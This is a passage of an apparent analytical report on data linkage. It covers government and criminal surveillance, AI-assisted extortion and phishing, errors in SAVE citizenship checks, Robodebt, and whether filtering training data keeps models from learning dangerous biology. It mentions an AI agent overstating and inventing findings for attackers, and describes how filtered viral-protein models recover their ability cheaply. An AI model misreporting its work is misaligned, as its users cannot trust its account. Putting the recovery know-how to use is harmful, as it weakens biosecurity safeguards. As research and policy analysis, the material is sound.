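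The clearest reported use of ELITE was in Woodburn, a mostly Latino farming town in Oregon. IBTimes UK reported that the tool had flagged the neighbourhood before officers made about 35 arrests there in October 2025. OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025) reports that lawyers reached only five of the farmworkers, and that all five were released after rulings that their detentions were unlawful. The harm to those five people is established, but ELITE's responsibility for it is less clear, since officers could have picked Woodburn without any software.

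DHS has also made it easier to search for a whole group. Its SAVE system originally checked whether individual immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025, DHS connected it to Social Security records and let states submit voter lists in bulk. An election official can now look for every non-citizen on a list, although the system has wrongly flagged some citizens.

### Everyday behaviour in Xinjiang

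China had built a much more intrusive system years earlier in Xinjiang, home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to collect information about residents and decide whom to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined the code of the mobile app that officers used to enter data and receive instructions.

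The platform drew on identity checks at roadblocks, phone signals, vehicle registrations, electricity use and forms that officers filled in during home visits. Each source had a limited use by itself, such as calculating an electricity bill or recording who passed a roadblock. The platform linked each person's records through identity card numbers, phone identifiers and number plates, so police could follow that person's movements and habits together.

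The app treated a wide range of lawful behaviour as suspicious, including avoiding the neighbours, rarely using the front door, using an unusual amount of electricity and having any of 51 internet tools, such as WhatsApp. It could also send an officer to investigate when records did not match, such as when someone drove a car registered to another person.

The police wanted to infer a hidden trait, disloyalty. Someone can check a guess that a blogger lives in Melbourne, but nobody has a reliable record of who is disloyal. The police therefore had no way to learn that their rules were wrong, and a person who had done nothing could hardly prove their innocence.

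According to a police bulletin in the *China Cables*, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Human Rights Watch later obtained a list of more than 2,000 detainees from one prefecture, Aksu. The reason listed for one woman was "links to sensitive countries", based on four phone calls from a foreign number. Chinese officials dismissed the *China Cables* as fabricated and described the camps as vocational training centres.

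Large numbers of police and a government willing to detain people on thin evidence mattered more in Xinjiang than advanced AI. Some of the cameras recognised faces, which requires machine learning, but many of the app's rules were simple conditions that any database can check, and officers collected much of the information in person. The authorities were already using the platform to send people to camps five years before the release of ChatGPT.

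People have since asked language models to help plan systems that join data. In its October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI described a user it had banned who appeared to be linked to a Chinese government body. The user wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and give early warning of journeys by Uyghurs and others considered "high-risk". By matching the names in police files to bookings, police could learn where people they distrust were going and get to the station before them.

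ChatGPT only helped write the proposal, and OpenAI had no evidence that anyone built the system. Building it would not require a language model, since Chinese rail passengers book with identity documents and police could match the numbers exactly. The report therefore documents only an intention, but the events in Xinjiang in 2017 are the reason to take that intention seriously.

### Soldiers in commercial data

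Data brokers collect personal information and sell people outside government many of the same facts that a government can demand. *Protecting U.S. National Security and U.S. Personnel from Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* (Sherman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes a test of this market funded by the Defense Department. The researchers set up one website in the United States and another in Singapore, then approached American brokers as customers.

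Researchers bought contact, health and financial details of thousands of active-duty service members, with names attached, for as little as $0.12 per person. The brokers made almost no serious checks on the buyers, and the researchers could limit some of the data to bases known to house special forces. A list of people in financial trouble might interest a lender, but if the list is limited to people at a special forces base, a foreign intelligence service could use it to find people to try to recruit.

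Phone location data can expose people even without names. Sherman also described an analysis by journalists who had obtained more than 3 billion location points through a US broker. Each point recorded only a device's place and time, and the locations of military bases are public. By combining the two, the journalists found 189 devices moving around inside a high-security German installation and up to 1,257 at Grafenwöhr, a large training area for US troops. Four phones travelled from Ramstein Air Base to brothels, and even one such trip could be used for blackmail.

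Device location records can be matched by position to the outlines of military bases. A short program can find each device that appears inside a base and then follow it home in the evening, so the method needs no modern AI. Fitness data caused a similar problem in 2018, when the running app Strava displayed users' routes on a public website. Researchers used the routes to follow what appeared to be American soldiers jogging around forward bases in Afghanistan.

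The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, has examined combinations that require more reading. Joseph Kirschbaum, its director for defence capabilities, described them at the same hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Threats and Challenges Posed to DOD Personnel and Operations from Adversarial Access* (2026). In one scenario, an adversary combines Navy press releases, private blogs and open radio transmissions from ships and aircraft to project an aircraft carrier's route. In another, the adversary starts with a service member's name, photograph and unit on an official page, finds relatives on social media and adds phone data to learn the family's routine.

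GAO's scenarios are hypothetical, but its investigators tested the second one and soon found brokers selling more data on military personnel. Kirschbaum warned that AI makes such information easier to exploit, but gave no measurement. AI is more likely to help in the carrier scenario, where someone has to read many posts to find the few that mention a port or a date, than in counting phones inside a fence, where it would add little.

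The tests prove that the data are for sale and reveal what the researchers said they do, but not that an enemy has used them to attack anyone. Sherman's testimony includes one case with a known attacker, drawn from a 2025 report by the Justice Department's inspector general. In 2018, someone told the FBI that a Mexican drug cartel had hired a hacker, who watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone number to get call and location records, and used the city's cameras to follow the official. According to the FBI, the cartel used the information to intimidate and, in some cases, kill potential witnesses and informants.

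That attack joined observation at the embassy, phone records and camera footage, and the inspector general did not attribute any of it to AI. The phone records were not a product that an ordinary broker sells, so the case is evidence that location data can be used to do harm, but not that the commercial market has caused any. The war in Ukraine provides similar evidence. John Doyle, a former special forces sergeant, told the senators that both armies reportedly use phone locations to target each other. Doyle runs a company that sells private phone service, so he stands to gain from concern about the danger, but battlefield use is more direct evidence than a scenario.

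### Criminals with stolen files

Someone who steals a company's files often has more than they can read. The files may contain salaries, bank balances, customer complaints and medical records in different formats. Working out which victim can pay, and what that victim most wants to keep secret, used to take hours.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, for much of the work of breaking into and extorting at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude helped choose what to steal, analysed the victims' financial records to set ransoms, some of which exceeded $500,000, and wrote threatening notes for each victim.

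The combined data were an organisation's accounts, which indicate how much it could pay, and its confidential records, which give it a reason to pay. The files already belonged to the same organisation, so understanding them was harder than matching them. A skilled gang could have done the same, but Anthropic thought that one person with AI had achieved what might otherwise have needed a team.

The same report includes a case closer to ordinary record linkage. A Russian-speaking criminal used Claude to analyse stealer logs, the files that malicious software copies from infected computers, which can include passwords and browsing histories. Each record on its own gives access to one account or shows one visit, but grouping the records by computer and sorting the sites by type gives a profile of the owner, which can help a thief decide which victims to pursue. A fixed list of websites could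 do some of this sorting, but a language model can also sort sites that are not on the list.

AI sometimes misinterprets stolen data. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Claude sorted stolen information by its value to an intelligence service, but it also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its work.

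OpenAI's October 2025 report on AI misuse found that attackers mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods, and that OpenAI's models had not given them new offensive abilities. When users apparently linked to China asked ChatGPT who had organised a petition in Mongolia and who funded an account critical of the Chinese government, it returned only public information. The profiles that Chen and colleagues built from public sources show that such information can still be dangerous once it is collected in one place.

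Both companies can see what users ask of their own products, so these reports are good evidence that criminals try such things. But they don't reliably show how common the attempts are, because each company chooses which cases to publish and neither can see what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer.

An experiment on targeted phishing gives firmer numbers. Phishing messages try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful links, and they work better when the sender knows something about the recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searched the web for a person's name, compiled a profile and used it to write an email. They divided 101 volunteers into four groups and measured how many clicked the link in their email.

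| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the volunteers and wrong for 4%. A page about someone's research and a page about their employer are both harmless, and most people want at least one of them to be public. Joining the two pages by the person's name provides a plausible reason to write to that person, such as an invitation to collaborate on their research subject.

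With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on 54% is roughly 20 percentage points either way. The experiment therefore cannot show that AI was exactly as good as the experts, but the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be due to chance. Much of that gap comes from personalisation, which the experts also provided, but AI made it possible without them.

The study also measured how many volunteers clicked a link, not how many would have lost money. They had agreed to take part in research, and no one tried to steal from them. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the list of targets is large, but they based this on an economic model, not criminals' financial records. The AI models they tested date from 2024, and the agents that identified Hacker News users two years later were much better at searching for people.

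## How often are the matches wrong, and what follows?

A phisher loses almost nothing by emailing the wrong person, but when a government acts on a wrong match, the person matched may be kept from voting or billed for money they don't owe. The number of wrong matches depends on how good the matching program is and on how many of the people it looks for are in the other dataset.

### When few people have a match

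Most of the experiments on language models guaranteed that a correct match existed. A blackmailer might instead have 100,000 customer records and search for each customer in a stolen patient file that covers only a few of them. For each customer missing from the file, the blackmailer could wrongly pick a stranger with a similar record.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the precision an attacker can expect:

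Precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

- π is the prior match rate, the share of the people searched for who have a true match in the other dataset.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall. Among people who have a match, it is the share for whom the program finds the right record.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of those same people for whom the program picks a wrong record.
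- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of people without a match for whom the program picks anyone at all.

The top line counts correct matches and the bottom line counts all the matches the program reports. Take invented rates of 0.50 for TPR, 0.02 for FMR and 0.01 for FPIR. This looks like a careful program, since it correctly reports nothing for 99% of the people who aren't there. In 100,000 searches it would produce:

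| People with a true match | Correct matches | Wrong record, true match exists | Wrong record, no true match | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 5,000 | 200 | 900 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 20 | 990 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 2 | 999 | 5% |

Every row uses the same program. From the second row down, the number of wrong matches hardly changes, while the number of correct ones falls tenfold with each row. Someone who tests the program only on people with a match will see the 96% and get no warning of the 5%. The operator also can't look up π, because that would require already knowing the true matches.

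### What a stricter threshold costs

The usual remedy is to raise the score a match needs before the program reports it. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts recall to 20%, FMR to 0.2% and FPIR to 0.01%. With one true match per 1,000 people, 100,000 searches would then give 20 correct names and about 10 wrong ones, for a precision of 66%. The operator loses 30 of the 50 correct matches. A hospital tracing patients with a faulty implant would not be happy with that, but a blackmailer may be, since 20 fairly reliable names are more useful to them than 50 mixed with a thousand wrong ones.

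A strict threshold also explains how Lermen and colleagues still estimated 9% recall when only one person in 10,000 had a match. A few people are extremely distinctive. The paper's invented sample profile describes a children's nurse in Nelson, British Columbia, who keeps ball pythons, brews mead and plays roller derby. An attacker can set the threshold above the score of any wrong match and keep only people like her. They remain just as distinctive when matches become rarer, so recall levels off instead of falling to zero.

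The 90% precision that went with that estimate is much less certain than the explanation, because the test included only 5,000 people without a match. A single false match among them would have lowered the estimated precision to about 4%, so there must have been none at that threshold. But zero false matches in 5,000 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 6 in 10,000, which would mean a precision of 1.5%. Lermen and colleagues warn that their estimates vary widely when matches are this rare.

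### Citizenship checks on American voters

Far fewer than one in a thousand people on American voter rolls are non-citizens, so any system that searches for them works under worse conditions than those in the bottom row of the table. One such system is SAVE, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened to bulk searches of voter lists in 2025.

Election officials had rarely used SAVE before then because they had to pay a fee, check one person at a time and supply an immigration number that election offices seldom have (Friedman and Orey, 2026, *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*). Searches are now free, and officials can use a Social Security number or its last four digits instead. SAVE compares state voter lists with Social Security records, immigration files and, more recently, passport records.

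According to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the government says it has checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential non-citizens. In early results that ProPublica obtained, SAVE identified 0.04% of voters as non-citizens, but for another 3.1% it either found no record or needed more information.

Many of the mistakes start with old Social Security records. Putterman (2026) reports that the Social Security Administration began recording citizenship only about 40 years ago and has relied on people to report changes in person. An immigrant who gets a Social Security number, becomes a citizen ten years later and never reports the change may still be listed as a noncitizen.

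SAVE is supposed to catch such cases by looking further. Campaign Legal Center, which is suing over removals based on SAVE, says in *What Is the SAVE System?* that the system checks Social Security data first and then, if they indicate a foreign birth, tries immigration and passport records. As of December 2025, however, SAVE could not search the immigration files without an immigration number, which Social Security often lacks. DHS could therefore hold proof that someone was a citizen and still flag them.

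SAVE may also fail to find a woman who registers to vote under her married name but never updates her Social Security record. Secretaries of state warned DHS in December 2025 that SAVE could misidentify married women who had changed their names, along with older Americans and naturalised citizens. The warning is plausible, but it does not show how many women SAVE has misidentified.

### How many of the flagged voters were citizens?

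In 2025, Texas ran its 18 million registered voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724 as potential non-citizens. Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026) quotes the state's announcement that 578 of them, or 21%, had since demonstrated citizenship. The true share of citizens may be higher, because the rest could include citizens who never answered the county's letter. The state also referred 117 people for investigation, and *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (Contreras, 2026) reports the first charges.

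The 578 known errors amount to one in every 31,000 voters checked. Few databases are that accurate, yet at least a fifth of the flags were wrong because so few of the voters were non-citizens.

Texas cleared 506 of the 578 because DHS had added passport data to SAVE after the state's first search. At least seven-eighths of the known errors therefore came from missing information. DHS made the results more accurate by joining another dataset, so objections to such systems on accuracy grounds can conflict with objections on privacy grounds.

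The best evidence since the November 2026 election is a study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, published on 7 December. In four jurisdictions with detailed data, 22% of the people SAVE flagged were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). The 22% is a share of flagged voters, though some coverage implied it was a share of all voters. If the same share applied to all 28,635 people flagged nationally, about 6,300 would be citizens, but four jurisdictions may not be typical. Travis County, Texas, said the state had previously verified the citizenship of 65 of the 97 people flagged there. The center concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the sole test of citizenship but is useful as a first screen, according to *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026).

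The errors seem to have had little effect on the election. A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026, and the Supreme Court revived it on 25 September. By then, a law against systematic removals within 90 days of a federal election already applied. Five weeks before the vote, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) found no purges large enough to matter. Now that the election is over, the 90-day limit no longer applies.

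### What the official accuracy rate measures

US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the DHS agency that runs SAVE, gave Congress much more reassuring figures in spring 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the agency had lowered its accuracy target from 99% to 97%, and actual accuracy had fallen from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025. The agency said cases had become more complex and it had lost experienced staff.

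These figures cover only the manual checks that staff make when SAVE's records conflict with someone's claim to be a citizen. They can't describe the whole system, because a 2% error rate across 65 million voters would mean 1.3 million errors, about 45 times the number of people flagged. They also don't measure precision, the share of flags that are correct, which a flagged voter or a county clerk needs to know. A system can be right in 98% of its checks and still be wrong about a fifth, or even nearly all, of the people it flags.

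### Utah's review

Utah's check of its whole voter roll shows how quickly a list of suspects can shrink. In January 2026, state officials said they had been unable to determine the citizenship of 71,314 voters from driver's licence records. SAVE reduced that number to 8,836, and a manual review reduced it to 486. *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* reports that the officials had by then confirmed one non-citizen, who had never voted.

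The final report, the Utah Office of the Lieutenant Governor's *Utah Voter Registration Citizenship Review* (May 2026), gives slightly different totals for the early stages and a very different result.

| Stage | Records checked | Confirmed as citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's licence records | 2,069,640 | 1,995,829 |
| SAVE | 71,256 | 62,339 |
| Manual review | 10,718 | 5,659 |

After the manual review, the state had 27 confirmed non-citizens, 25 likely ones and 5,007 people it could not classify. The last group had grown from 486, probably because Utah had passed a law in the meantime that required documents or a database match rather than just a signed statement of citizenship.

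The 52 confirmed and likely non-citizens are about one in 40,000 of the voters reviewed. Even if all of them were among the 8,917 people SAVE could not confirm, they would make up only 0.6% of that group. The state concluded that SAVE and the licence records could reliably confirm that someone was a citizen but not that someone wasn't. SAVE found no match for 5,001 of the 5,007 unresolved voters and for six of the 27 confirmed non-citizens, so a missing record could not separate the two groups.

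Better matching would not have prevented some of the bad registrations either. Fourteen of the 27 people had ticked a box saying they were not citizens, and election staff registered them anyway.

### Errors that fall on particular groups

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. If a system checks a million voters, 50,000 of them naturalised citizens, and wrongly flags 1,000 people, the overall error rate is 0.1%. If all 1,000 are naturalised, the error rate is 2% for naturalised citizens and zero for everyone else.

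The evidence on SAVE suggests the same, although no source gives separate rates for naturalised and native-born voters. More than 70 county clerks in Missouri complained that their lists included people they had personally registered at naturalisation ceremonies. The immigration agency says its most common errors involve citizens born abroad who never obtained an official record of citizenship, and people who became citizens as children through a parent.

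Failed searches affect a different group. Nearly three in five of Utah's 5,007 unresolved voters had listed a birthplace in the United States, and about 2,000 had records more than 20 years old, which predate the state's requirement for a licence or Social Security number. Because naturalised citizens are more likely to be falsely labelled and people who registered decades ago are more likely to have a search fail, a state that treats both results as suspicious will burden two groups for unrelated reasons.

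### The right person and the wrong conclusion

A flag can be wrong because the program joined two people's records, because a record was out of date, or because someone drew a bad conclusion from accurate information.

| Source of error | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | The records of two women named Jane Smith, only one of them a citizen, get mixed up | More identifying fields or a stricter threshold |
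| Outdated data | Social Security still lists a naturalised citizen as a foreigner | Newer records |
| Decision rule | An official treats "no record found" as "not a citizen" | A different rule |

A stricter threshold helps only with the first of these problems. An outdated Social Security entry for a naturalised voter still belongs to that voter, so the match may get a perfect score.

An accurate match can also be unlawful. In February 2026, a federal judge found that the IRS broke the law by giving ICE roughly 42,700 of the 47,289 taxpayer addresses. Exact matches on name and taxpayer number would seldom have confused two people. The disclosures were unlawful because ICE had not supplied proper addresses of its own. A better matching program would probably have led the IRS to find more taxpayers and unlawfully disclose more addresses.

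The IRS found only 3.7% of the people ICE asked about, but that figure is weak evidence about the quality of the matching. Some of the rest may never have filed a tax return, and others may have filed under details that ICE didn't have. A last known address may also be years old, so officers could go to a stranger's home even when the match is correct.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm on a far larger scale through a bad decision rule. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the annual income in people's tax records with the income they had reported every two weeks while claiming benefits. When the figures seemed to conflict, the system often divided the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one.

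Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the full year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate A$1,000 of unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and issue a demand to repay some of the benefits. Both records are accurate and belong to the right person. The error comes from assuming that people earn the same amount all year, when many benefit claimants have irregular work or have just lost a job.

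The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million, which it later refunded. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The scheme didn't need AI, or even difficult record linkage, because the tax and welfare agencies already had names and birth dates to match.

Robodebt also left it to people to disprove the government's calculation. The government sent them a letter about the discrepancy and asked them to explain it, often with payslips from years before. If they had lost the payslips or never saw the letter, the government could still use the averaged figure to calculate their debt. It saved the cost of checking, so it had little financial reason to find out how often the method was wrong.

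### Who has to disprove the match

A fraudster whose matches are 5% correct wastes time on 19 strangers for each real target. Better models will reduce this wasted time, but for now errors protect some people, particularly when few of the people searched for have a true match. An agency avoids the wasted time if it can make the flagged people do the checking. It can then act on every match, and the wrong matches are the main harm.

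Election officials have handled SAVE's flags differently. Missouri told counties to suspend flagged voters' registrations. Florida law gives people 30 days to respond to a notice before officials remove them from the rolls. In Texas, some counties investigated, while others sent letters and cancelled the registrations of people who did not reply. A voter who has moved may miss the letter and learn of the mistake only at the polling place.

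Utah did more of the checking itself before sending out the notices that the new law required. Its staff reviewed licence records again, looking for misspelt names and mistyped birth dates, and confirmed another 5,659 people as citizens. Without that review, each of them would have had to produce a document such as a passport or birth certificate, or lose the right to vote in state and local races.

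## Can an AI model combine harmless training data into dangerous knowledge?

Pooling data during training leaves only the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, rather than a joined table that a clerk could check. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets slightly better at predicting its training text. If a thousand documents would be easier to predict given a fact that none of them states, these adjustments may gradually build that fact into the weights, even though a search of the training data would not find it.

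Developers often try to keep a model from learning something dangerous by removing documents that state it from the training data. This filtering fails if the model can work out the removed information from the documents that remain.

### An unnamed city

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this ability in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (continued its training) on distances and directions between places with labels such as "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 km away. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as about 16,900 km, which puts it on a circle with a radius of roughly 3,100 km around a point in the mid-Atlantic. Distances from two more cities are usually enough to narrow this to a single place, in this case Paris. No training example connected Paris with that label.

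The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any distances or letting it reason step by step. Across five hidden cities and ten training runs, it named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had learned to choose a common local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, giving the right answer an average probability of 57%.

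Four other tasks hid different kinds of facts.

| Task | What each training example contained | Hidden fact | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance or direction from a numbered city to a known one | Which city it is | Correct 56% of the time |
| Coins | The result of a coin flip | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but its probabilities separated 70% from 80% heads in 22 of 24 runs |
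| Functions | An input and an output | The formula | Correct for most simple formulas, weak on more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed formulas | Which two formulas | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% average probability on the right value |

Parity is the closest to the XOR example, since the sum of several random bits reveals nothing about any one of them.

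GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. But Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences about anything dangerous. They had built each dataset around its hidden facts, whereas in ordinary training data a few clues are scattered among millions of unrelated documents.

### Two facts about strangers

In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested what looks like an easier inference and got the opposite result. They invented people with names such as BlissfulHarbor and trained a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights until it could reliably repeat facts about them. One fact might be that BlissfulHarbor was born in 2010, and another that XenoGlimmer was born in the same year. When they asked for birth years like XenoGlimmer's, the model was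 right 5% of the time, no better than guessing among the 20 possible years. Putting the two facts next to each other in the training text raised this only to 6%. With both facts in the prompt, the model was right every time.

The model therefore had difficulty retrieving the facts, though it could easily reason from them. When the researchers trained it to recite two people's birth years before comparing them, it was 93.5% accurate at judging whether the years matched. But it could never recall which other person shared someone's birth year, so its answers to questions like the XenoGlimmer one stayed near chance. Four other models, none larger than 13 billion weights, had the same weakness.

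The design of the tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Each hidden city had about 5,000 training examples, all supporting the same answer. Working out XenoGlimmer's birth year required linking two facts that the model had stored separately. If this explanation is right, filtering is most likely to fail where a large body of permitted text points to the same conclusion. A conclusion that depends on two isolated facts is harder for a model to reach during training, although anyone who finds both facts can put them in a prompt.

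Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and Hu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested anything as capable as GPT-4. The models' failures are weak evidence about what current models can do. In a related case, Claude Fable 5.2 traced anonymous reviews to their authors, but each review was in the prompt, so the model did not have to combine clues it had seen only in training.

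### Genetic sequences and their effects

Policy on this concern is most developed in biology. Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences by predicting missing or upcoming letters, much as language models learn from text. The sequences show which arrangements occur in nature, but not what each one does. Laboratory measurements can show, for instance, that one variant of a virus evades antibodies better than another, but without the sequences, nobody can tell which genetic difference is responsible. A model trained on both may learn how changes in a sequence tend to affect a trait, and then predict the effects of changes that no laboratory has tested.

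Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that such linked data matter most because cells and bodies are too complex for a model to predict traits from sequences alone. They call this an assumption and acknowledge that several models already use sequences, without any measurements, to predict how well viruses will replicate.

### What happened when developers withheld viral data

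The developers of two well-known open models deliberately left viral data out of the training data. ESM3-open's developers removed sequences unique to viruses from the protein model's data, as well as sequences from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins (Black, Hanke and colleagues, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, 2025). Evo 2 is a whole-genome model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, and its developers excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms (Arc Institute, *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, 2025).

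Both models became worse at tasks involving viruses. A standard test compares a model's ranking of mutations by their effect with laboratory results. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that Evo 2 scored an average of 0.034 on human viruses. That is close to useless, but measuring how much of the weakness is due to the missing data would require a second Evo 2 trained with that data included.

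Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with a smaller kind of model in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions of ESM-2, an older protein model, with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The loss was greatest in the largest model, whose score for ranking viral mutations fell by 0.124.

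Filtering out viral data hurt larger models more because they would otherwise have gained more from it. Between the smallest and largest size, the score on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for models trained with viral data and by only 0.071 for those trained without it. On non-viral proteins, both groups improved equally. This is good evidence that filtering can remove a specific ability, though the researchers trained each model only once and used a single design.

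### Putting the data back

Anyone can continue training an open-weight model, and most viral sequences are already public. Someone could therefore take a model whose training data was filtered and train it on the public sequences that were left out.

Black and colleagues tried this with Evo 2, fine-tuning it on genomes of viruses that infect humans. Its predictions improved slightly for viruses still absent from its training data, but not significantly more than those of a control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria. They also tested whether it could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies, again without training it on that virus. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this test and a perfect predictor scores 1. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59, which is better than chance but worse than the 0.8 scored by an existing specialised tool.

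Wei and colleagues recovered more by fine-tuning Evo 2, which raised its score on viral mutations from 0.034 to 0.164. This was close to the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. They described even the improved performance as modest and not readily exploitable.

In the clearest test, Maiwald and colleagues gave their filtered models the withheld proteins, then compared these models with the unfiltered versions. On average, the models regained almost all the performance they had lost to filtering, for less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model. The cost grew with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. That figure excludes finding and preparing the data, which is easy for public protein sequences but may not be for other kinds of data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes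 that when the data are public and the weights are open, filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse a model but does not block them.

### What the models worked out without the data

A model can relearn what its developers withheld if the data is put back. This doesn't show whether the model can infer the missing knowledge from permitted data, but the same experiments partly answer that question.

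The filtered ESM-2 models improved on viral mutations as they grew larger, even though their training data contained no viral proteins. Their gain of 0.071 is 36% of the unfiltered models' gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%. The models evidently learned something about viral proteins from other proteins, which obey the same chemistry.

What a model learned about one group of viruses did not carry over easily to another. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, the model's performance fell mostly on those families, so training on the rest had not made up for the missing data. Wei and colleagues found a similar limit when fine-tuning Evo 2. Training on some species helped it predict a closely related species it had not been trained on, but the benefit was much smaller, or absent, for more distant relatives.

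In the ESM-2 experiments, retroviruses accounted for most of the performance lost when viral proteins were filtered out of the training data. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, suggest that models learn retroviruses well because many of their proteins have counterparts in the genomes of ordinary cells. A filtered model would still be trained on those counterparts, so it should have performed better on retroviruses than on other families. The counterparts may help, but they were clearly a poor substitute for the viral proteins themselves.

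Wei and colleagues also found useful information inside Evo 2 before any fine-tuning. They used laboratory results for some viral mutations to fit a simple statistical formula to the model's internal activity, and the formula's ranking of other mutations scored 0.159. They took this as a sign that the knowledge was already in the model. However, the same procedure scored about 0.10 with Llama, a text model that had not been trained on DNA sequences. Roughly two-thirds of the score therefore required no biological model, and the formula was itself fitted using viral data.

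Another ESM-2 experiment allows a rough estimate of combination uplift. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the largest model, one trained with viral sequences and one without, on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. The table shows both versions' scores on viral mutations. The second row is calculated from the gaps the researchers report.

| Viral sequences in training | Before adding measurements | After adding measurements |
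|---|---|---|
| No | 0.141 | 0.214 |
| Yes | about 0.257 | about 0.305 |

The best score with one of the two datasets missing is 0.257, so the combination uplift is about 0.05. Adding viral sequences alone raised the score by 0.116, adding measurements alone raised it by 0.073, and adding both raised it by 0.164, which is less than the sum of the separate gains. The datasets partly substituted for each other, unlike the two halves of the XOR example. Because the measurements came from non-viral proteins, the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain from viral sequences linked to measurements of the viruses' own traits.

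The table also shows that permitted data restored some of the missing ability. Measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the filtered model's original gap on this benchmark and 33% on another.

Models can thus infer hidden facts from scattered evidence in simple, purpose-built tests, and a protein model can learn something about viruses without training on any. None of these experiments tested whether a model could assemble a complete dangerous capability from data that reviewers had cleared, so that idea is an extrapolation from their results. Maiwald and colleagues also point out that no benchmark yet translates scores like theirs into an ability to cause harm.

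### Biosecurity Data Levels

If public data can easily undo a developer's filtering, an obvious alternative is to control the data themselves. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data while leaving almost all other science open. Some of the people who ran the filtering experiments, including Maiwald and Black, helped write the scheme.

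| Level | Data covered | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range and survival in the environment, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Only for people with accredited identities |
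| BDL-3 | Data on transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use, inside a secure environment |
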